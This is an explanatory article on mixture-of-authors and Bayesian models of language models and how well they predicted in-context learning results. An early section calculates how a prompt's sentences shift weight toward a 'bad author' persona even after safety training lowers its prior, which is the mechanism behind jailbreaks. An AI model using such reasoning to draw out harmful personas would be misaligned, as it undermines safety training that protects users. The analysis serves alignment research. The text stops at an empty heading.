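# Toy statistical models of language models and how well they predicted alignment behaviour

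## Language models as mixtures of authors, and how to score a prediction

A toy statistical model of a language model is a mathematical description of how the language model produces text, simplified enough to solve on paper and precise enough to test. The best-known toy models assume that, because a language model learned from the writing of many people, its output should resemble text from a mixture of authors, as if it picked an author at random and then wrote as that author would. The words already on the page are evidence about which author is writing, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given evidence, determines how much each word should count.

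Since 2021, researchers have applied this picture to how language models learn tasks from examples, to prompts that get around safety training, and to cases where training on a narrow set of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. A toy model is most useful if it predicts the result of an experiment before researchers run it. Judging whether it did so takes some mathematics and a standard for when to credit it with a prediction.

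### Next-token prediction and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Formally, it is a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | tokens so far). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls this procedure autoregressive sampling.

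In pre-training, the developer runs a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights (the network's numerical parameters) to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Accurate probabilities minimise this penalty. For example, if a passage continues with "yes" in 70% of cases and with "no" in the rest, a network that gives "yes" the probability q has an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that lowering the penalty is equivalent to lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the training text and the model. With unlimited representative data and complete training,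 the model's distribution would match that of the text.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text and answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. To turn it into a chatbot, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and a character, the Assistant, and have the model write the Assistant's lines (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). A prompt can produce some of the Assistant's behaviour. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Setting behaviour through examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Post-training changes the weights by training the model further on sample dialogues, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards (reinforcement learning). Marks and colleagues hold that this training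 selects and refines one persona, a character with stable traits, from among those the model learned in pre-training.

The argument that a model approximates its training text applies only to pre-training. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earned a reward, rather than matching a body of text. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the same networks after training to follow instructions, on five collections of dialogue. The base models gave human replies roughly the same probability per token as their own samples, as expected if both came from a single distribution. The instruction-tuned models gave high probability to their own output and markedly lower probability to human replies. So the mixture starts out as a better description of base models than of the chatbots that most alignment research studies. Even for base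 models, the comparison is a weak test for hidden authors, because any predictor that matched the overall distribution would pass it, whatever its internal workings.

### The two-author mixture

For any number of authors, Kang and colleagues write the mixture as an integral:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the dialogue so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the speaker's unseen beliefs, mood and goals. We can read the equation as drawing a speaker from those who might have produced c, then drawing an utterance from that speaker. The training text does not label z, so the best predictor has to give each possible speaker a weight and take the weighted average of their predictions.

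Two authors are enough for most purposes. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this form:

P = a·P(bad) + (1 − a)·P(good)

P(bad) is the distribution of text from a badly behaved author, P(good) is the distribution from a well-behaved one, and a is the prior weight on the bad author, before any prompt. Wolf and colleagues point out that any language model's distribution can be written as a weighted sum of this kind, for instance by sorting the sources of its training data into two piles. The equation therefore rules nothing out unless we also assume that the two authors write differently enough to be told apart by their text, and that a prompt shifts the weights according to Bayes' rule.

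Bayes' rule is easiest to handle in odds. After a text s, the odds on the bad author are the prior odds, a/(1 − a), times the ratio P(s | bad)/P(s | good). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum over sentences:

log-odds(bad | s₁…sₙ) = log[a/(1 − a)] + Σ log[P(sᵢ | earlier text, bad) / P(sᵢ | earlier text, good)]

Each sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence, which is positive if the bad author was more likely to write it and negative if the good author was.

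Suppose the bad author has a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and every sentence in the prompt is three times as likely under the bad author as under the good one. After four sentences, the odds of the bad author are 81 to 99, just short of even. After a fifth, they are 243 to 99. Now suppose that safety training has cut the prior by a factor of 100, to 0.01%.

| Sentences seen | Weight on the bad author, prior 1% | Weight on the bad author, prior 0.01% |
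|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 40% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 66% |

With the lower prior it takes nine sentences to pass 50%, four more than with a prior a hundred times larger. If r is the likelihood ratio per sentence, the bad author's probability passes one half once n exceeds log[(1 − a)/a] / log r. Dividing a small prior by 100 therefore adds about log 100 / log r sentences, which is 4.2 for r = 3, and a further hundredfold cut to one in a million adds about four more. If the two authors write so much alike that r is only 1.1, the same hundredfold cut adds about 48 sentences. If the prior were exactly zero, no prompt could raise the bad author's probability, but training that only makes a behaviour rare does not reduce the prior to zero.

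In this account, a prompt supplies the sum on the right and leaves the prior unchanged, while a round of training changes a. This is a simplification, because training could just as well change how the bad or the good author writes, and the formula does not show which of these changes happened.

A prompt cannot produce every possible mixture of authors. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) works out the limits for an ideal Bayesian predictor. On average a prompt narrows the mixture, but an atypical prompt can widen it. In the table, for example, four bad sentences take the predictor from near certainty about the author to almost complete uncertainty. The paper also considers a predictor of coin tosses that starts with equal weight on every possible bias. After any sequence of tosses, its weights have a single peak, so no prompt can make it behave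 like a mixture of just two different coins.

Real networks may not behave like this. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) describes conditions under which they would. A network trains on many sequences, each from a freshly drawn hidden source. If the network can represent the ideal predictor and training converges, its predictions on such sequences become indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones. The same paper warns that results from such simplified data cannot accurately predict how full-scale language models behave. Richer toy models, including one in which each source is a hidden Markov model (a chain of unseen states that emit words), are still very different from internet text.

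### The martingale property

Bayes' rule implies that a Bayesian's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how probable it considers the observations that lead to them. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. One can check for the property without knowing a or r.

Suppose each sentence is either rude or polite. The bad author is rude 60% of the time and the good author 20%, so a rude sentence is three times as likely under the bad author, as before, and a polite one is half as likely. With a prior of 1%, the chance that the next sentence is rude is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.204. A rude sentence would raise the bad author's weight to 0.006/0.204, or 2.94%. A polite one would lower it to 0.004/0.796, or 0.50%. The rise is larger than the fall but less likely, so the expected weight is still 1% (0.204 × 2.94% + 0.796 × 0.50%).

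The average uses the predictor's own probabilities for what comes next. A user who types one rude sentence after another isn't choosing sentences according to those probabilities, so the steady climb in the table above doesn't violate the rule.

Because hidden authors are hard to observe, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) states the property in terms of predictions. Given the observations so far, the probability of a particular outcome at the next position must equal its probability at any later position. In the example, the sentence after next is rude with probability 0.204 × 0.2118 + 0.796 × 0.2020, which is again 0.204. This form of the property holds only for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. The paper's example is a drug trial with results for half of its 100 patients. If a language model fills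 in the missing results one by one, its forecast for any given patient should be the same, on average, whether or not it filled in others first. Stories are not exchangeable, because shuffling the sentences changes the story. De Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability to the mixture of authors. It says that, under mild conditions, a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it can be written as independent draws from a hidden source, with a prior over sources. A model that fails the check on exchangeable data is therefore not doing this kind of Bayesian inference over any set of hidden authors.

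The property also applies to the researchers. If supporters of a toy model would have counted either result of an experiment as support, neither result supports the model. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the property with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both fear and the lack of it counted as proof of guilt, because witches supposedly put on a bold front.

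### Where the picture came from

Shannon's 1951 work on letter statistics treated text as draws from a probability distribution. In 2022 and 2023, three works of very different rigour developed the idea of treating a modern language model as a population of authors.

Andreas (2022) gave the most formal of them in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one unnamed author. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by an A-type or B-type author does not, so a good predictor has to infer the author's type from the opening. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a proposition from the first set is twice as likely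 to come from an A-type author as from an O-type author, and after five in a row the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the A-type author.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. These shares were close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

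From this Andreas tentatively concluded that real language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then drive what the models write. The evidence from real models came from already published findings. In one, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The mixture model implies the direction of these changes, but Andreas did not derive their sizes from it. The encyclopedia experiment shows that a network can learn hidden authors when the experimenter has put them in the data, but it leaves open how closely web text resembles the encyclopedia.

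In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus reached a wide audience with the essay "Simulators". It compares a model trained on prediction to a set of physical laws, and the characters in the model's output to things that move under those laws. The characters, which janus called simulacra, have goals that the simulator running them need not share. The essay argues by analogy and gives no way to calculate how often a given character would appear.

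Shanahan and colleagues brought janus's terms into the academic literature. They describe a chatbot as maintaining a distribution over characters and refining it as the dialogue proceeds, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks it to reveal the object. If the user can regenerate the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. A player who had settled on an object at the start would not do that. The game does test their description, but Shanahan and colleagues report no counts, and they note that a chatbot with hidden notes could write its object down. Their discussion concerns base models. They say they aim to provide a vocabulary for describing behaviour, and they take no position on whether characters exist as separate representations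 inside the network.

### Scoring a prediction

Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a theory deserves more credit for a result it predicted than for one it was built to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the dispute. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes held that when a hypothesis was proposed makes no difference to its value. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests why timing matters. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then lists the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person's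 hundredth guess far more, because the earlier successes are evidence of a reliable method.

A researcher can use the two-author mixture to predict a result, fit it, or explain it afterwards. To make a prediction, the researcher measures r = 3 on one set of texts and writes down, before running the test, that a model with a prior of 0.01% will pass one half at the ninth sentence. To make a fit, the researcher records how often a behaviour appears at each prompt length, then chooses a and r so that the curve runs through the points. A later explanation is one given after hearing, for example, that a chatbot turned rude halfway through a long conversation, by saying that a rude author must have gained weight. If the chatbot had turned polite, it would have been just as easy to give the same explanation with a polite author.

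Four questions separate these relations in practice, and a toy model earns predictive credit to the extent that the answers are yes.

1. Did someone state the result before the data came in?
2. Could the result have gone against the model?
3. Did the model do better than a rival with as many free parameters?
4. Did it carry over to language models or behaviours on which nobody had fitted it?

On one view, a result that was already known can support a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit counts in favour of general relativity on this view, although astronomers knew of it long before Einstein explained it. By the same reasoning, a toy model can gain some support from an old experiment that its author did not draw on. Outsiders can rarely check what an author used, and a theorist who knows a result may tailor a model to it without noticing,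 so a forecast dated before the experiment is much better evidence.

Roberts and Pashler point out in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit does not show what other results the theory could have fitted, so it does not show whether the theory risked failure. The two-author mixture does take a risk when the sentences in a prompt carry equal evidence, because its log-odds must then lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of sentences. The prior sets the line's starting height and r sets its slope. Adjusting these two numbers lets the model match any two measurements that rise with prompt length, so the third measurement is the first that can contradict it. The looser claim that more bad examples bring more bad behaviour risks very little, because almost any account of learning implies it.

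That is also why the comparison with a rival matters. Alan Musgrave proposed that a prediction counts as novel only if the best competing theory does not also make it. For a curve of behaviour against prompt length, the competitor might be a power law with two constants that does not assume a mixture of authors. If the power law fits equally well, the data support a smooth rise but don't test whether the language model follows Bayes' rule.

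Data can strongly support a hypothesis that was fitted to them. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets with replacement from an urn of black and white tickets, sees what fraction are black, and proposes that the urn holds about that fraction. The data support this hypothesis well because nobody doubts how draws from an urn work. With language models, however, it is unclear whether anything inside them works like draws from a set of authors. A prior and a ratio that describe one model's behaviour become informative about the mechanism when the same constants, or a rule fixed in advance for changing them, also describe a larger model or a different behaviour.

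## Learning from examples as inference about a hidden concept

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this ability follows from the mixture picture. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". On their account, the model has already learned how documents of this kind continue, and it uses the examples to infer which kind it is reading, not to learn how to match names with nationalities.

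### The theory

The hidden source in this model is a concept, θ, which determines the statistics of a whole document. Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states. Each state produces a token, and the next state depends only on the current one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. In Wikipedia biographies, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation.

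A prompt instead consists of n independent examples separated by a delimiter, such as a line break. Each example has k − 1 input tokens and one output token. All the examples share one concept, θ*, but each starts afresh, so the text jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" where a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. Such text is very improbable under the pre-training distribution, and most of the proof shows that the model can still identify θ*.

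If the language model matches the pre-training distribution exactly, its prediction is the mixture integral given earlier, with concepts in place of speakers:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ

By Bayes' rule, the weight on each concept is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the prompt. Dividing every weight by the prompt's probability under θ* changes none of their proportions and leaves

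p(θ) · exp(n·r(θ)), where r(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

Here r is the average evidence per example for θ over θ*. For the right concept, r is zero, so the exponential factor stays at 1. If r converges to a negative number for a wrong concept, that concept's factor shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With r = −0.5, its weight relative to θ* falls by a factor of about 150 after ten examples and about 22,000 after twenty.

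Whether r is negative depends on two opposing effects. Inside an example, each token is on average evidence for θ*. The expected amount at position j is KLⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of that token and the one that θ implies. At the joins between examples, the odd format can produce misleading evidence for θ. The distinguishability condition requires that, for every wrong concept,

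KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The first error term, ε_start, is log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability that a document with concept θ* begins in any given state. The second grows as concepts differ more in how they use the delimiter. With 100 hidden states, c cannot exceed 1%, so ε_start is at least log 100, or 4.6. If each token supplies 0.5 units of evidence and the delimiter term is zero, an example needs at least ten tokens to satisfy the condition. Longer examples satisfy it more easily because they add evidence without adding joins.

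When the condition holds, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as n goes to infinity, but the theorem does not give the number of examples needed. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, proved that in a related setting, uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially fast with only a few examples. For concepts that fail the condition, Xie and colleagues proved under extra assumptions that the additional error falls roughly as 1/k, because those concepts make predictions similar to θ*'s.

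The main result rests on these assumptions:

- Documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the language model matches their distribution exactly.
- Certain hidden states always produce the delimiter, and no other state does.
- The probability of moving to a delimiter has an upper limit under the wrong concepts and a lower limit under θ*.
- Examples begin in states much like those that follow a delimiter under θ*.
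- Under θ*, every transition, starting state and token has a probability above zero, and the prior covers the whole family of concepts.
- θ* belongs to the family of concepts behind the pre-training data.

Statisticians call the last assumption well-specification. If θ* lies outside the family, the weight goes to the known concepts that fit the prompt best, and further examples can make the model more certain of a wrong task. On this reading, examples can only retrieve a task from pre-training. We cannot check well-specification directly for a real language model, because nobody can list the concepts behind internet text.

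### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset they built so that they could control the concepts. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a table gives the token for each pair. The entity stays the same at least 90% of the time, as the subject does in a biography, while the property changes according to the concept. They used five equally likely concepts to generate 1,000 documents with about ten million tokens in total. Researchers later reused GINC to study post-training.

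Xie and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, with 4, 12 and 16 layers, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. They gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. With 64 ten-token examples and a vocabulary of 50, accuracy was 60%, 81% and 85% for the 4-, 12- and 16-layer transformers and 96% for the LSTM.

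In-context learning disappeared when the pre-training data contained only one concept or had random transitions. So the networks needed a mixture of concepts in the data, as the theory implies. They also failed on prompts from five new concepts, which fits the well-specification assumption. If GPT-3 worked the same way, it should also fail on tasks unlike any in its training data.

GINC also reproduced several quirks of large models. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a version with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, the network did better with no examples than with a few, then recovered with more examples. But the developers of GPT-3 had already reported gains from more examples and larger models, as well as datasets on which the model did better without examples, and other researchers had found that the order of examples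 matters. Xie and colleagues cited these results, so GINC was matching known behaviour, which tested the theory only weakly. The matches do show that a small synthetic system can behave like GPT-3, which is useful for experiments.

The closest thing to a prediction was that longer examples should help even when they resemble the test question less, because the text of an input is evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy on short passages, and five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%. The gain was in the predicted direction but under one point, and other accounts could also explain why more text helps. As a control for length, the researchers also repeated the five short examples, which gave 69.6%. That result does not fit easily with the formula, which counts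 a repeated example as new evidence.

### Random labels

Outside GINC, researchers could not choose the hidden concept, so they changed the labels in the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples from each of 26 datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. In one condition they replaced each correct label with a random one from the possible answers. An ordinary learning algorithm would have nothing to learn from such data. Across six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, performance generally fell by no more than five points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes lowered performance more. For example, replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups.

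Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They also said in-context learning might not work if the model hasn't already learned that link. In a joint post for the Stanford AI Lab blog, Xie and Min presented the result as evidence for the Bayesian account. They argued that random labels remove one source of evidence about the concept, but the inputs, the set of labels and the format still help the model identify it.

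The theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Suppose a review carries the fitting label 90% of the time under the ordinary concept of sentiment, and both labels are equally likely under a "noise" concept. If the labels are random, each example raises the log odds of noise by an average of log 0.5 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or about 0.51. After 16 examples, the odds of noise have grown by a factor of about 3,500. A Bayesian would keep labelling reviews correctly if its prior odds of noise were below about 1 to 3,500, and would start guessing if they were higher. Nobody had stated this prior in advance, so the random-label result is consistent with the theory but doesn't count as a successful prediction.

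The result was also less general than the averages suggested. Min and colleagues themselves reported a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at 17 classification datasets separately and found that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points, on average, for each percentage point of labels made wrong. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored 80 points lower on a hate-speech dataset when all the labels were wrong than when all were correct. Labels mattered least on tasks where the model did little better than guessing even with correct examples, because its performance had little room to fall.

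Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with as many examples as each prompt could hold, and measured both accuracy and the probability that the model gave to the right label. Wherever a model did better than guessing when given correct labels, random labels almost always lowered that probability. The largest model, Llama-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues pointed out that Min and colleagues had mostly used smaller models and only 16 examples, while the damage from random labels grows with both model size and prompt length. The change is also harder to see in accuracy, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without switching to another.

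### Flipped labels

Random labels show whether a model uses the link between inputs and labels. Reversing every label, so that good reviews are labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive", shows whether it can learn a link that contradicts its training. Wei, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using six two-way classification tasks with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score near 0%, and one that ignored it would score as well as it did without the reversal.

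The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. No version of the original GPT-3 fell clearly below 50%, and neither did Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 test prompts per dataset and again found that flipped labels swayed larger models more.

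Retrieval can also explain adaptation to flipped labels if the reversed task is among the known concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) presents this adaptation as consistent with Bayesian learning. This version of retrieval also predicts how quickly the model should adapt. If each concept produces its own label 90% of the time, every flipped example shifts the log-odds towards the reversed concept by log 9, or about 2.2. Even a reversed concept with a prior of one in a million becomes more probable than the ordinary one after seven examples, and after ten it has over 99.9% of the weight. From then on, the model should be as confident with flipped labels as with ordinary ones.

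Kossen and colleagues, however, found that their models learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but with less confidence than they reached with ordinary labels. Their confidence levelled off at this lower level even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but did not remove the gap. Kossen and colleagues therefore rejected the claim that large models override what they learned in pre-training. Their disagreement with Wei and colleagues is partly about the measure, since a model can choose the flipped label most of the time and still be less sure of it. Neither result fits a simple choice between two fixed concepts, which would lead a model to adopt the flipped labels almost completely or not at all.

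Whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples remained in dispute. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts with up to eight examples, and concluded that prompts cannot change what labels mean at this scale. The main evidence was an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative. On a set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct examples and 47.4% with flipped ones. Eight flipped examples therefore switched about half of its answers, which looks more like examples and prior knowledge having roughly equal influence than like labels having a fixed meaning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025)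 reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped tasks to some extent.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured this balance in four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They gave each model twelve examples with ordinary word labels, and then the same examples with the labels swapped. For each prompt, they subtracted the log-probability of the other label from that of the label that fit the examples. Half the sum of the two results measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words.

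| Parameters | Follows the examples | Follows word meaning | Net preference for the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster, so the apparent new ability in large models is a gradual shift in the balance between the two. The last column equals the difference between the other two by construction, so it does not test whether evidence adds up as Bayes' rule requires. The direct tests of Bayesian updating do test that.

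Post-training can shift this balance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction training had weakened. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, however, post-training made both influences about 2.5 times stronger and left their ratio almost unchanged. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that relied only on examples in the prompt performed very poorly with flipped labels, while models that also received further training did much better.

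### Retrieving a task or learning a new one

A model that follows flipped labels may still be using a familiar task and reversing its answers, so tasks with no familiar answer test the retrieval reading more directly. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the researchers, which could not have been in any training data, and asked models to tell from examples who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. The models may already have known how to compare writing styles, but they had to learn these two styles from the prompt.

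*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated task recognition from task learning on 16 datasets. It measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, so that only their general look could help the model. To measure learning, it used arbitrary labels, such as numbers reassigned for each prompt, whose meaning the model had to get from the examples. Recognition worked even in models with 350 million parameters, but it hardly improved with larger models or more examples. Learning improved with both, and in the largest models it outperformed recognition at 32 examples. A single model can do both, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

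Gao and Gao worked out how models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels. In the middle layers, attention heads store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. For a new sentence, heads in the upper layers match it to the stored classes and copy the corresponding labels into the answer. The models learned this lookup procedure in pre-training and got the pairing of labels with classes from the prompt. To test this, the researchers copied the output of twenty of the upper heads from a prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the opposite class. This reproduced about 60% of the change in the answer caused by the full swap of sentences in Qwen3-4B, about half in Llama-3.2-3B, and all of it in SmolLM3-3B.

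A defender of retrieval can reply that the lookup procedure is itself the retrieved concept. Pan and colleagues allow for this, saying that learning arbitrary labels might be an advanced form of recognition. Xie and Min made a similar suggestion in their post after discussing Frieda Rong's experiment, in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. They proposed that a concept might combine several parts, including general operations such as copying and swapping. This extension may be right, but it removes the theory's most testable implication, because if the known concepts include "whatever rule the examples follow", no success on a new task can count against well-specification.

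Later work on simplified tasks suggests why models trained on GINC failed on new concepts. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer linear functions from examples. With little variety among the training tasks, the networks solved only tasks of the kind they had trained on. With more variety, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. GINC had five concepts, so too little variety may explain the failure. The assumption of an exact fit is also questionable. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the ideal predictor for a fixed set of training tasks treats every prompt as one of those tasks, but trained models also solve others. In its analysis, this ability appears partway through training, before the model memorises the training tasks,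 and a theory that assumes a perfect fit leaves out this stage. The emphasis had changed enough by 2026 that a review of the field, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), reserved the term "true" in-context learning for success on tasks outside pre-training.

The retrieval reading misled research about what examples can teach, mainly through the conclusions people drew from random labels. Xie and colleagues had proved a result about prompts whose concept the model already knew. The random-label experiment used familiar tasks, for which prior knowledge was often enough, so it could not show what happens on unfamiliar ones. Rong's counterexample was already public in 2021. The first detailed rebuttal came within three months of Min and colleagues' paper, and by mid-2023 several groups had shown that models learn new links between inputs and labels, so most of the field was misled only briefly.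 Krishna Kumar's paper shows that the stronger claim still had defenders in late 2025.

Retrieval still describes well how models use a few examples of a familiar task, and why they need so many examples to override a familiar meaning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

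## Testing whether real models follow Bayes' rule

The experiments with labels could not settle whether language models follow Bayes' rule when combining evidence, because nobody knew which hypotheses a model was using or what prior probabilities it assigned to them. Testing models on coin tosses and other simple random data avoids much of this difficulty. For any stated prior, a researcher can calculate exactly what a Bayesian would predict next, and some requirements of Bayes' rule hold whatever the prior.

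### Three checks on generated data

Falck and colleagues designed checks of the martingale property that need only a model's output. The model read n observations, then generated m more, each added to its prompt before the next. The researchers repeated this up to 200 times and compared the generated sequences with those of a simulated Bayesian.

Suppose 50 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias included 15 that came up 1. A Bayesian who started with equal weight on every possible bias gives the next toss a 16/52 chance of coming up 1, or 30.8%. By the martingale property, the expected value of every later toss is also 30.8%. The drift check therefore takes the average of the first half of the generated tosses and subtracts the average of the second half. The difference should be zero apart from sampling noise.

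The pair check compares how often a toss and the next one are both 1 with how often a toss and a more distant one are both 1. For this Bayesian, both rates are 9.87%. If the Bayesian knew that the coin's bias was 30.8%, both would be 9.47%. The difference of 0.40 percentage points is the variance of the Bayesian's posterior distribution for the bias, so a model that fails this check has no consistent level of uncertainty about the bias.

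The spread check estimates the bias from each generated sequence and measures how widely the estimates vary. With four times as much data, a Bayesian's spread should fall by about half.

Falck and colleagues ran these checks on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. The data were coin tosses with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and short patient records listing fever and a diagnosis. The prompts for coins and numbers described the data as independent draws from one source, so the order should not have affected the models' predictions.

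On coin tosses, most models passed the drift and pair checks when they generated half as many tosses as they had read, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when they generated twice as many tosses as they had read, and when they generated ten times as many, the models that Falck and colleagues tested drifted steadily towards 1. On the bell curve with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short sequences. GPT-3.5 failed in a different way, generating numbers with a variance of only 0.711. The prompt stated a variance of 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that, so no Bayesian who accepted the prompt could produce such numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

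In the spread check, the estimates from Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 narrowed more slowly than Bayes' rule requires as data accumulated. An unusual prior could not easily explain this, because GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with little data. That would require a strong prior close to the true bias, which would have kept the spread small with more data too. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models trained to follow instructions and generally did worst, so Falck and colleagues suspected that this training had made them less Bayesian.

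Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The evidence against the hypothesis that it is exactly Bayesian is strong, especially on the bell curve. The failures on long sequences are harder to interpret, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues raised this problem themselves, so they concentrated on shorter sequences. Drift over a long sequence is therefore little guide to the size of the error in a single prediction.

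### A wrong prior or wrong updating

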